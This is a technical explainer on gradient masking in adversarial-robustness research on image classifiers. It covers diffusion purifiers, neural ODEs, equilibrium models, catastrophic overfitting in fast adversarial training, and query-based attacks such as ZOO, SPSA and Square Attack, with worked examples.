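Some iterative purifiers have a defective gradient, although the length of the loop isn't the main reason. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. Unless the attacker enables this, the input has no differentiable connection to the output. Kassis and colleagues attribute the published robust accuracy of about 92% to this omission. When they included the missing derivatives, a majority vote over 128 purified copies was right for only 25.8% of images with one classifier and 27.7% with another. Accuracy was 2.7% and 4.3% when a single misclassified copy among the 128 counted as a success for the attacker.

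Du and colleagues examined a purifier based on an energy function U, a network that gives low values to realistic images. The purifier moves downhill on U for 1,500 steps and adds a little noise each time:

x_(k+1) = x_k − (η²/2) ∇U(x_k) + η z_k

The derivative of one step is I − (η²/2)H, where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of U. The original network used leaky ReLUs, which are two straight lines joined at a corner. This makes U piecewise linear, so H is zero almost everywhere and the derivative of every step is exactly I. The exact gradient of the whole loop is therefore the same as BPDA's. It neither vanishes nor explodes, but is better described as "shattered" because it misses all the bends in U that do the purifying.

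Du and colleagues trained a similar network with a smooth activation function, which has useful second derivatives. Its accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under an attack with exact gradients. So the gradient remained useful even through 1,500 steps when each step had a meaningful derivative. They also suggest that leaky ReLUs cause trouble by making the gradient vanish. At a slope of 0.05 per layer, five layers shrink the gradient to about 3 × 10^(−7). But this happens only where every unit along the path is on its shallow side, and PGD doesn't use the gradient's size anyway. The missing second derivatives seem the better explanation. The smooth network is a different model, so its result doesn't settle how robust the original is.

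### How much robustness is left

At a budget of 8/255, an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier has no robust accuracy. DiffPure keeps about 40% when the attack uses exact gradients and the score is averaged over many purifications. Du and colleagues found 41.8% with fifty purifications, and Kassis and colleagues found 39.5% with a majority vote of ten. These results are close even though the two groups used different code and classifiers. Both figures are upper bounds, but they have so far been much more stable than the earlier ones.

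The results on ImageNet are similar but noisier. DiffPure's reported robust accuracy was 44.4% for the WideResNet-50-2 classifier with a budget of 4/255. DiffAttack lowered this to 31.3%, and exact gradients lowered it to 34% in one test and 29.7% in another. Du and colleagues measured the 34% on only 100 images, so it doesn't show that DiffAttack is stronger than exact gradients.

More recent designs have made modest gains. Li and colleagues retrained the diffusion model to turn noised adversarial images back into clean ones. They tested this purifier, ADBM, with the same exact-gradient attack they had used on DiffPure, and it kept 47.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 42.2% for a five-step version of DiffPure. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples reached 64% to 71% at this budget. But when the attacker used ℓ2 changes of length 1, which none of these models had seen in training,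 the classifiers dropped to about 30%, while DiffPure kept 60.8% and ADBM 63.3%.

Attacks that don't use gradients mostly fail on these purifiers. In tests by Kang and colleagues, DiffPure kept about 83% accuracy against two query attacks, SPSA and Square Attack. If the gradient were useless, we would expect attacks that ignore it to do at least as well as attacks that follow it. They did far worse, though randomness also makes it harder for a query attack to compare outputs.

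Changing the rules for the attacker can remove nearly all the remaining robustness. Kassis and colleagues dropped the limit on how much each pixel could change and required only that the altered image stay close to the original according to LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to people. Their attack passes the image through a series of adjustable smoothing filters, which spread each change over neighbouring pixels. Against this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. The one-number example suggests that this happens because natural images vary a great deal in their broad patterns of light and colour, so a purifier has to let such changes through. These results can't be compared directly with the 40%, because the attacker may change individual pixels by more than 8 colour steps.

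### Neural ordinary differential equations

The adjoint method came to DiffPure from another kind of network, the neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). An ordinary residual network computes x + f(x) at each layer, so each layer adds a correction to its input. A neural ODE turns the layers into continuous time. It starts at x(0), follows the equation

dx/dt = f(x(t), t)

and outputs x(1). A solver approximates this path in small steps, each of which acts like a layer. Many solvers are adaptive: they estimate the error of each step and try again with a smaller one if the error is too large.

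Some researchers hoped to make these networks robust by making the equation stable, so that nearby starting points could not end up far apart. One way is to have paths converge on fixed points. With dx/dt = −k(x − a), the distance from the point a is multiplied by e^(−k) between t = 0 and t = 1. The input gradient is multiplied by the same factor, which for k = 100 is about 4 × 10^(−44), close to the smallest positive number that single precision can store. As with the toy purifier, adversarial examples can still exist if a slightly different input is drawn to a fixed point with a different label.

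SODEF is a defence that adds a stable neural ODE to a classifier. Lee and Kim tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The classifier alone had 53.7% robust accuracy, so it had probably already been adversarially trained. Adding SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.8% when the attack computed gradients with the adjoint method, but accuracy was 49.3% when Lee and Kim differentiated the solver's steps directly. SODEF had apparently made the classifier slightly less robust, and errors in the adjoint method's gradients had hidden this.

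A stable equation can also keep the distance between two paths constant instead of shrinking it, as dx/dt = Wx does when W is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −W). The exact gradient then neither vanishes nor explodes, so any masking has to come from the solver. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang and co-authors (2020) built networks on this principle and trained them only on clean images. One version, a residual network with a stabilised block as its first layer, kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031, which was better than a comparable network trained on adversarial examples.

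Huang and co-authors traced much of this apparent robustness to their adaptive solver. The solver masked the gradient from PGD but did not stop the Carlini–Wagner attack or SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. The masking may occur because a small change to the input can alter the number and size of the solver's steps, while the computed gradient treats those steps as fixed. The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients, so its success suggests that the solver distorted the gradient but left it usable.

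### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model replaces a stack of layers with a single layer f and looks for a point that this layer leaves unchanged:

z* = f(z*, x)

The solver starts from some z and updates it until it stops changing. The model then classifies z*. Nobody has to differentiate the search, because the equation itself gives the derivative:

dz*/dx = (I − ∂f/∂z)^(−1) · ∂f/∂x

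In one dimension, with f(z, x) = az + bx, the derivative of the fixed point with respect to x is b/(1 − a). This is the same usable slope as in the Defense-GAN example when the search converges.

The formula is correct only at a true fixed point. Suppose a = 0.99 and the solver starts from z = 0 and stops after 50 simple updates. Its output is about 39.5bx, so the real slope is 39.5b, but the formula gives 100b. An error in size alone wouldn't affect PGD, but with many dimensions, some directions converge more slowly than others, and the formula exaggerates the slowest ones most. A pixel's derivative adds up contributions from all of them, so its sign can be wrong. Software usually also solves the equation for the gradient approximately, which adds another error.

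Yang, Pang and Liu (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found that adversarial training makes these conditions more likely. The trained models needed more solver steps to reach equilibrium, and some never properly reached it. The solver's forward path also no longer matched the one used to compute the gradient, so standard attacks overestimated robustness. The researchers strengthened the attacks by estimating gradients at intermediate points along the solver's path. Against these attacks, adversarially trained equilibrium models were about as robust as ordinary deep networks of similar size.

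## How this differs from vanishing and exploding gradients in training

Vanishing and exploding gradients were a problem in training neural networks long before anyone tried to use them against attackers. In training, the weight gradient vanishes or explodes, and the developer wants to fix it. A network can learn normally and still give an attacker no usable input gradient, even though training and attack share most of the same calculation.

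### The training problem and its remedies

The problem is most severe in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Hochreiter (1991), in *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, traced the failure of early deep and recurrent networks to vanishing gradients. In 1994 Bengio, Simard and Frasconi analysed both vanishing and exploding gradients, with a derivation for a single hidden unit. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended it to networks with many units, whose state s changes at each step according to

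s_t = W σ(s_(t−1)) + W_in u_t + b

where u_t is the item that the network reads at step t. To find how the error at step t depends on the state at an earlier step k, training multiplies t − k matrices together. Each is the transpose of W times a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ. Let γ be the largest slope of σ, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. If W stretches every vector by less than 1/γ, each factor shrinks whatever it multiplies, and the influence of early items dies away exponentially. Gradients can explode only if W stretches some vectors by more than 1/γ, but this doesn't guarantee that they will. (Pascanu and colleagues state the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of W, but their proof needs the largest singular value, which can be bigger.)

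The weight gradient adds up contributions from all the steps, so it usually doesn't vanish as a whole. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, the first of a hundred words contributes about 0.00003 times as much as the last, so the network learns short-range patterns and misses long-range ones. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) points out that a derivative near zero doesn't show whether the output is independent of the early word or the network is badly configured. An evaluator who finds an input gradient near zero has much the same difficulty, since the model may be insensitive to small changes or may only look that way.

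Pascanu and colleagues illustrate the exploding case with a linear network that has one weight w and no input, so that s_50 = s_0 · w^50. The derivative with respect to w is 50 · s_0 · w^49. For s_0 = 1, that is about 0.3 at w = 0.9, 50 at w = 1 and 5,300 at w = 1.1. The second derivative explodes too, so the error surface has a steep wall, and an ordinary training step taken at the wall can throw the weights far away. Their remedy is clipping. If the gradient g is longer than a chosen threshold, training replaces it with

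threshold · g / ‖g‖

which keeps the direction and limits the length. They suggest that this works because the wall usually borders a wide, smooth valley, so a short step leads back into it.

Clipping does nothing for vanishing gradients, whose remedies mostly keep the factors in the product close to 1. Careful initialisation scales the random starting weights so that the signal neither grows nor shrinks much from layer to layer. Normalisation rescales the values inside the network throughout training. A skip connection, as in a residual network, makes a layer's derivative equal to the identity matrix plus the derivative of the correction the layer adds. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, uses gating. *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) explains that its memory units feed back into themselves with a weight near 1,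 which lets signals and gradients travel across long stretches of time.

An attacker has little use for clipping, because FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's signs.

### One backward signal, two gradients

Backpropagation computes the weight gradient and the input gradient together. Take one layer that receives a vector a and computes h = Wa + b, and let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to h. The weight in row i and column j of W multiplies a_j and affects only h_i, so its derivative is δ_i · a_j. The input a_j affects every h_i, so its derivative is the sum of W_ij · δ_i over all i. In matrix form,

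∂L/∂W = δ aᵀ

∂L/∂a = Wᵀ δ

Backpropagation then multiplies Wᵀδ by the slopes of the layer below to get that layer's δ. At the first layer, the input a is the image x, so training uses δxᵀ to change the weights, while an attack uses Wᵀδ to change the pixels.

For example, a unit with weights (2, −1), input (0.5, 0.2) and δ = 0.1 has a weight gradient of (0.05, 0.02) and an input gradient of (0.2, −0.1). If δ is zero, both gradients are zero. Because both gradients depend on δ, "free" adversarial training can use a single backward pass to update both the weights and the adversarial change to the image. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) compare this method with their own in *Fast is better than free*.

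The standard remedies for training therefore also help attackers. Initialisation, normalisation and skip connections all keep δ from vanishing or exploding as it propagates back to the first layer, and multiplying it by that layer's weights then gives the input gradient.

The training gradient and the attack gradient share a signal only if they are computed from the same weights, image and loss, and in practice all three differ.

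| | Training | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights | The input |
| When | Before the model is in use | After the weights are final |
| Loss | Error on the true label, which training lowers | Error on the true label, which the attacker raises, or on a chosen wrong label, which the attacker lowers |
| Examples behind each gradient | A batch of many | Usually one |
| Who loses if the gradient fails | The developer | The attacker |

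Training requires a gradient that is useful on average, at the weights it passes through, whereas an attacker needs a useful gradient at a particular image, with the final weights. The first layer's δ can also be zero while later layers have a nonzero δ and keep learning.

### How a network learns first and hides its gradient later

Defensive distillation saturates the softmax only after training, when the defender resets the temperature to 1, so the weight gradient doesn't vanish while the network learns. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, tested whether the rest of the procedure matters. They skipped the first network and its soft labels, trained a single network at a high temperature and then reset the temperature. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy and resistance to attack were about the same as with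 full distillation, which suggests that the temperature change causes most of the effect.

Nayebi and Ganguli's gradually rising saturation penalty has a similar effect, because the network can learn the task before many of its units saturate. With PixelDefend or Defense-GAN, the defender can put the purifier in front of a classifier that is already trained. Training the classifier never required a gradient to pass back through the purifier, so a vanishing gradient there doesn't affect the classifier's weights.

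Successful ordinary training can also make gradients vanish. The cross-entropy of a confident, correct prediction is close to zero, and so is its gradient. The developer can take this as a sign that the network has little left to learn from that image, but an attacker using the same loss has almost no gradient to follow, as with the ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues tested.

### Aiming at a wrong label

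In this last case, the attacker can get a large gradient from the same network by pretending that a wrong label is the true one. For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to logit i is

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i

where p_i is the probability of class i, and y_i is 1 for the class that the loss treats as correct and 0 for the others. Suppose a distilled network has logits of 500, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. In single precision the probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. With the true label, y is (1, 0, 0) and the gradient is (0, 0, 0). If the attacker chooses the second class as the target, y is (0, 1, 0) and the gradient is (1, −1, 0).

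The attacker then lowers this loss, which means lowering the first logit and raising the second. The input gradient is the gradient of z₁ − z₂, the same difference that Carlini and Wagner's loss uses, although the attacker hasn't removed the softmax. (This assumes that the software combines the softmax and the logarithm into one operation. If it computes them separately, it may try to multiply an infinite derivative by zero.)

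The steep sigmoid from the first section behaves the same way. At x = 0, its loss for the true class has almost no slope, but its loss for the wrong class, −log f(x), has a slope of −1000. One step against that slope moves x to 0.5, which the classifier gets wrong.

Katzir and Elovici tested such attacks on a distilled network that classified images of two MNIST digits. At a temperature of 30, distillation made the logits roughly 15 times larger. Distillation stopped FGSM and its iterated version on most images, but the targeted versions of both succeeded, as did the Carlini–Wagner attack. They were surprised that the targeted versions worked better, because with two classes, moving away from one should be the same as moving towards the other.

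In exact arithmetic, FGSM takes the same step whether it raises the true-label loss or lowers the wrong-label loss. If q is the probability of the wrong class, the first follows q times the gradient of z_wrong − z_true, and the second follows 1 − q times the same gradient. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so the steps differ only if the computer rounds q to zero. Katzir and Elovici recognise that distillation exploits limited precision, but they also claim to have proved it "highly effective" against untargeted attacks. Their proof shows only that the true-label gradient tends to zero as the temperature rises. It doesn't cover an untargeted attack that uses logits, or an attacker who tries each wrong class in turn and accepts any that works.

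Like the logit losses, the targeted loss repairs only the softmax, so it doesn't help when the hidden units are saturated.

### Would blocking targeted attacks make a network untrainable?

Katzir and Elovici draw a much broader conclusion from the same calculation, arguing that a defence can't block white-box targeted attacks without destroying the network's ability to learn. The order of the classes is arbitrary, so a developer could swap two labels and train the network just as well. Training starts from random weights and needs a large gradient wherever the error is large. A targeted attack calculates the loss as though someone had swapped the labels, so the error is large and the gradient must be large too. They conclude that if a defence removed that gradient, the network could not have learned from its mistakes.

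The argument explains why saturating the softmax is so weak a defence. But a network needs to learn only until training ends, and doesn't have to remain easy to retrain with different labels. Katzir and Elovici accept this in their conclusion and suggest training a network first, then obstructing its ability to learn. Nayebi and Ganguli's penalty had already done something similar, and Brendel and Bethge undid its effect by lowering the gain in a copy of the network. An attacker who has the weights can often reverse such an obstruction without harming the original model.

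A purifier is a stronger counterexample because the classifier behind it can stay fully trainable. Suppose the purifier g rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels, like the staircase in Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER. The gradients at the first layer are then

∂L/∂W = δ g(x)ᵀ

∂L/∂x = g′(x)ᵀ Wᵀ δ

The staircase function g has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the input gradient is zero for every loss, targeted or not. The weight gradient contains g(x) but not g′(x), so a developer could still train the network from scratch on the staircase's output. A defence can therefore block the input gradient without making the network untrainable. The attack still works, because the attacker can replace g with the identity on the backward pass.

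Adversarially trained networks contradict the claim more directly, because they learn and also resist attacks. Adversarial training replaces each training image with an adversarial version of it:

minimise over θ: the average over images of max over allowed η of L(θ, x + η, y)

where η is the change to the image. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks in this way, using PGD for the inner maximum. One classified 99.20% of clean digits correctly and 97.66% under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1. They also computed its exact robustness with mixed-integer linear programming, a method that doesn't follow gradients and so can't be misled by them. For 96.7% of the digits, no change within the budget caused an error, so every targeted attack on those digits must fail. (The exact calculation took too long at a budget of 0.3 and for networks trained on harder datasets.)

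Katzir and Elovici wrongly treat a large gradient as if it guaranteed a successful attack. The attacker can tell from the values of 1 and −1 which logits to change, but not whether any allowed change to the image is enough. Suppose the true logit leads by 5, and changing every pixel by up to ε can reduce that lead by at most 20ε. The attacker has a good gradient, but no attack with ε below 0.25 can succeed.

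### Masking that training produces by itself

Adversarial training can also hide a network's gradient, especially if it uses a weak attack. PGD needs a backward pass for every step, so many researchers have tried to save time by training on FGSM or another single-step attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network can reduce its loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust or by changing the shape of its loss surface so that FGSM no longer finds harmful examples. Both solutions can bring the training loss close to its minimum. They compare the second to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way that its designer didn't intend.

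A one-dimensional classifier might have its boundary at 0.35 and a narrow dent in the loss around x = 0 that reverses the slope there. FGSM starts in the dent, moves the wrong way and lands on −0.5, which is classified correctly. The point 0.5 is still misclassified, and an attack that starts just outside the dent will find it.

Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of distortion in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and co-authors had trained on ImageNet, using examples from the Step-LL attack. Step-LL takes a single step that moves the image towards the class with the lowest score. The table gives the share of test images each network misclassified at a perturbation budget of 16/256.

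| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on Step-LL examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step-LL in two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Small random step, then Step-LL | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Step-LL examples made on another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The trained network looks robust only to the attack it trained on. Taking a random first step and then following the gradient fooled it more often than following the gradient for both steps, so the gradient at the original image was less useful to the attack than a random direction. Step-LL examples made on this network were also weaker against undefended networks. They fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinary Inception v3. If the network had only learned to recognise strong examples, its examples should have been just as strong against other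 networks.

This gradient had not vanished, since its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. The loss curved so sharply near each image that the gradient was accurate only for small changes to the image, which makes this case closer to an exploding gradient.

Once this happens, training no longer corrects it. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that masking keeps useful adversarial examples out of the training data, since the weak attack can't find them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore generated some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training could not influence. This reduced the masking, and an attack with two gradient steps again did better than one with a random step followed by a single gradient step. But the new networks were still about as vulnerable to white-box iterative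 attacks as the earlier ones.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that networks in FGSM training sometimes became fairly robust and then suddenly lost almost all of that robustness. They named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) stresses that the network overfits to the weak attack, not to the training images.

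Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded the event in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the one at a random point within the budget around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

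The weight gradient had not failed in any obvious way. In a similar run by Wong and colleagues, the finished network classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, but none under a PGD attack. A developer who watched only the accuracy on clean images and under FGSM would have thought training was going well.

Wong and colleagues avoided the collapse at this budget by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget, which gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD with their best step size. They thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel change forced to the full +ε or −ε, which removes most of that variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety wasn't essential. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller,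 and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with its step reduced from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.35%, against 45.60% for FGSM with a random start. Random starts stopped working at larger budgets, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%.

"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. A tiny random change to the image was enough to switch on many of its ReLUs, which changed the direction of the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The paper could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so its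 remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation budget tested, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

There are other explanations for the collapse. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, focus on the smallest entries of the input gradient. FGSM changes a pixel by the full ε even if its derivative is almost zero, and they improved training by leaving such pixels unchanged. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that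 controls a network's answer, and say that there is still no systematic explanation.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights many times within an epoch to examine the event more closely. The collapse took about 75 batches, but the directions of the training attack and PGD had begun to diverge 200 to 300 batches earlier. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also compared the collapsed weights with a running average of recent weights, which was still robust. Along the straight line between the two, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

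This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network collapses because collapsing lowers its loss, and with the jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw. The timing may explain the difference, since Pan took measurements close to the collapse and the loss could fall later. Pan also recalculated the networks' normalisation statistics before each test, and reports that the effect disappears without this step. Pan suggests that growing logits saturate the softmax, a possible example of such a drift, which would flatten the loss and stall short attacks. Pan argues for this mechanism mathematically but doesn't isolate it in an experiment. The fall in gradient alignment is better evidence for a misleading gradient than for a vanishing one.

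To prevent the collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on a validation set drops too far. This worked in a training method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and adversarial images, but not in plain FGSM training.

An evaluator can miss the collapse by using too few attack steps. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse, but ten-step PGD broke the network. Training with more attack steps makes a collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) says multi-step adversarial training avoids gradient masking, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw catastrophic overfitting in networks trained with two-step PGD, at larger perturbation budgets than with FGSM.

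## Attacks that only query the model

An attacker can ignore the gradient, feed the model different inputs and compare its outputs. A score-based attack compares the probabilities or logits that the model returns, while a label-only attack uses only the predicted class. Neither needs to backpropagate through the model, so a purifier's thousands of steps don't prevent the attack by themselves, though they make each query slower. An outsider attacking a remote service often has to work this way, and researchers who have the weights sometimes do too when a defence has made the gradient useless.

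### What a finite step can see

A derivative gives the best direction for an infinitely small step. As Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out, a query attack instead measures how the output changes over a step of finite size. The simplest such measurement evaluates the function at a distance h on either side of x:

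slope ≈ ( f(x + h) − f(x − h) ) / 2h

For the steep sigmoid, f(x) = sigmoid(1000(x − 0.3)), single precision stores the derivative at x = 0 as zero. An attacker can instead estimate the slope from two queries as (f(h) − f(−h))/(2h). With h = 0.4, f(0.4) is almost exactly 1 and f(−0.4) is 0, so the estimate is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Because the estimate is positive, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 moves to x = 0.5, which the model misclassifies. With h = 0.001 the estimate is zero, because the step is too short to reach a part of the curve where the output changes.

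The same thing happens with the toy purifier, which moves every input to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before passing it to a gently sloping classifier, sigmoid(10(u − 0.35)). At x = 0, a step of 0.0001 in either direction leaves the purifier's output at 0, so the estimated slope is zero. A step of 0.1 in either direction changes the purifier's output to 0.1 or −0.1, where the classifier returns 0.076 and 0.011, and the estimated slope is 0.32. The classifier's slope without the purifier is 0.28. The attacker therefore recovers roughly the slope that BPDA gets by leaving the purifier out of the gradient calculation, without needing to know what the purifier does.

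### Estimating the gradient of an image

An image has thousands of pixel values, and the attacker needs a direction for each. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate one derivative at a time:

g_i = ( f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

where e_i is 1 at value i and 0 elsewhere, and h = 0.0001. Each derivative takes two queries. An input to Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

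ZOO therefore updates only 128 values at a time. For large images, it first searches for a 32-by-32-pixel change and enlarges it to cover the whole image. If that fails, it moves to finer grids and uses most of its queries on regions where the image has already changed a lot. On undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, ZOO fooled the model on every image when any wrong class counted as success, with changes only slightly larger than those of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. On Inception-v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, using up to 192,000 derivative estimates for each. Chen and colleagues also altered an image of a bagel until the model classified it as a "grand piano", which took 15,227 updates, or about 3.9 million queries.

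ZOO's tiny step makes it a good substitute for a gradient that the attacker can't access, but not for one that is broken. On the steep sigmoid or the toy purifier, a step of h = 0.0001 would give a gradient estimate of zero.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), the method that Uesato and colleagues used, changes every pixel at once. It draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and computes

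g = v · ( f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) ) / 2δ

then averages g over many draws of v. Suppose the true gradient for a two-pixel image is (3, −1). With v = (1, 1), the measured slope is 3 − 1 = 2 and the estimate is (2, 2), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. With v = (1, −1), the slope is 4 and the estimate is (4, −4). The average of the two is (3, −1), the true gradient.

A third method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws its directions u_i from a normal distribution. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) introduced it as an attack for cases where the number of queries is limited. The estimate, as Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, write it, is

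g = (1 / 2mσ) · Σ_i ( L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i) ) · u_i

for m directions and a typical step of σ per pixel. On average it equals the gradient of a blurred loss, the mean of L(x + σu) over all u. Blurring turns a cliff into a slope. For the steep sigmoid with σ = 0.2, the blurred function has a slope of 0.65 at x = 0. A draw of u = 0.5 tests 0.1 and −0.1, finds no difference and adds nothing to the estimate. A draw of u = 2 tests 0.4 and −0.4 and adds 5. Only 13% of draws reach past the boundary, but among twenty draws there is a 94% chance that at least one does. With σ = 0.01, practically none ever would.

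Random directions give noisy gradient estimates, and the noise grows with image size. Each entry of an SPSA estimate is the correct derivative plus a random mixture of the others. For a linear function with n derivatives of equal magnitude, averaging over m directions gives the right sign for a given pixel with a probability of about Φ(√(m/(n − 1))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a hundred directions, that is 57% for a CIFAR-10 image and 51% for an input to Inception-v3. An attack can still make progress with 57% of the signs correct, because the small gains add up over thousands of pixels, but it needs more steps.

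Uesato and colleagues compared the three methods on an undefended ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 2/255, using 100 ImageNet images and at most 300 steps. The table gives the model's remaining accuracy under each attack.

| Samples per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

They ran ZOO without its shortcuts for large images, which puts it at a disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, all three methods reduced accuracy to 0% within 32,768 queries per image, and SPSA reduced it to less than 5% after 2,048.

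### SPSA against PixelDefend

PixelDefend is the clearest test case for these methods because its unrolled gradient vanishes. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to attack the whole system, including the purifier, on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of up to 8/255 reduced accuracy to 10%.

Uesato and colleagues give the starting accuracy as 75%, but that figure comes from FGSM examples made on the bare classifier. Song and colleagues had found an attack that left 46%, so the fair comparison is between 46% and 10%. The 10% was measured on only 100 images, so its likely range is roughly 5% to 18%. Uesato and colleagues also attacked their own version of PixelDefend, which improves the whole image by gradient descent instead of choosing each pixel value in turn. Song and colleagues had tried gradient descent and found that it made images less probable. It worked for Uesato and colleagues once they let the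 PixelCNN predict a continuous range of brightness instead of 256 separate values. This weakens the earlier argument that an attacker's gradient search would struggle for the same reason.

Despite these caveats, the result is convincing, because BPDA left 9% accuracy at the same budget. The two attacks have little in common, and the researchers ran them on different implementations of the purifier.

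SPSA needed far more computation. It used 8,192 samples per step for up to 100 steps, so an image that was still classified correctly after 100 steps took at least 800,000 runs of the purifier. Uesato and colleagues accept that a longer search might have found more adversarial examples. They also used SPSA on a classifier that first compresses each image as a JPEG, a step with no useful derivative. On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 2/255, examples transferred from the same classifier without compression had reduced accuracy to 15%, and SPSA reduced it to 0%.

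### Random search

Random search doesn't estimate a gradient at all. At each step the attacker tries a random change u of size μ and keeps it only if the loss goes down:

x_(t+1) = x_t + μu if f(x_t + μu) < f(x_t), and x_t otherwise

Here f is a loss that the attacker wants to lower, such as the gap between the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. The attacker only checks which of two values of f is smaller, so the attack does not depend on how steep f is. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and two co-authors published in 2020, is the best-known attack of this kind. Each of its proposals changes a square patch of the image.

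Square Attack needs few queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with a limit of 1,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 colour levels. The attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on 99.4% of images, and the successful attacks took 112 queries on average. On ImageNet it fooled a ResNet-50 99.5% of the time, with an average of 134 queries. ZOO needed hundreds of thousands of queries, but it also minimised the size of the change, which is a harder task.

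Whether random search works better than following a gradient depends on the model. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that may change only a few pixels. On networks trained to resist such attacks, a random search called Sparse-RS failed to break 35% to 61% of images, while a competing attack failed on 75% to 84%. On an ImageNet transformer, random search did worse, failing on 40.3% of images compared with 30.5% for a gradient attack.

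### When the scores are flat too

All the attacks so far need the scores to change when the image does, and a saturated softmax can prevent this. The distilled network from earlier, with logits of 500, 0 and 0, outputs probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. If the attacker finds a change to the image that lowers the first logit to 200, the probabilities are still 1, 0 and 0, so a score-based attack discards the change as useless.

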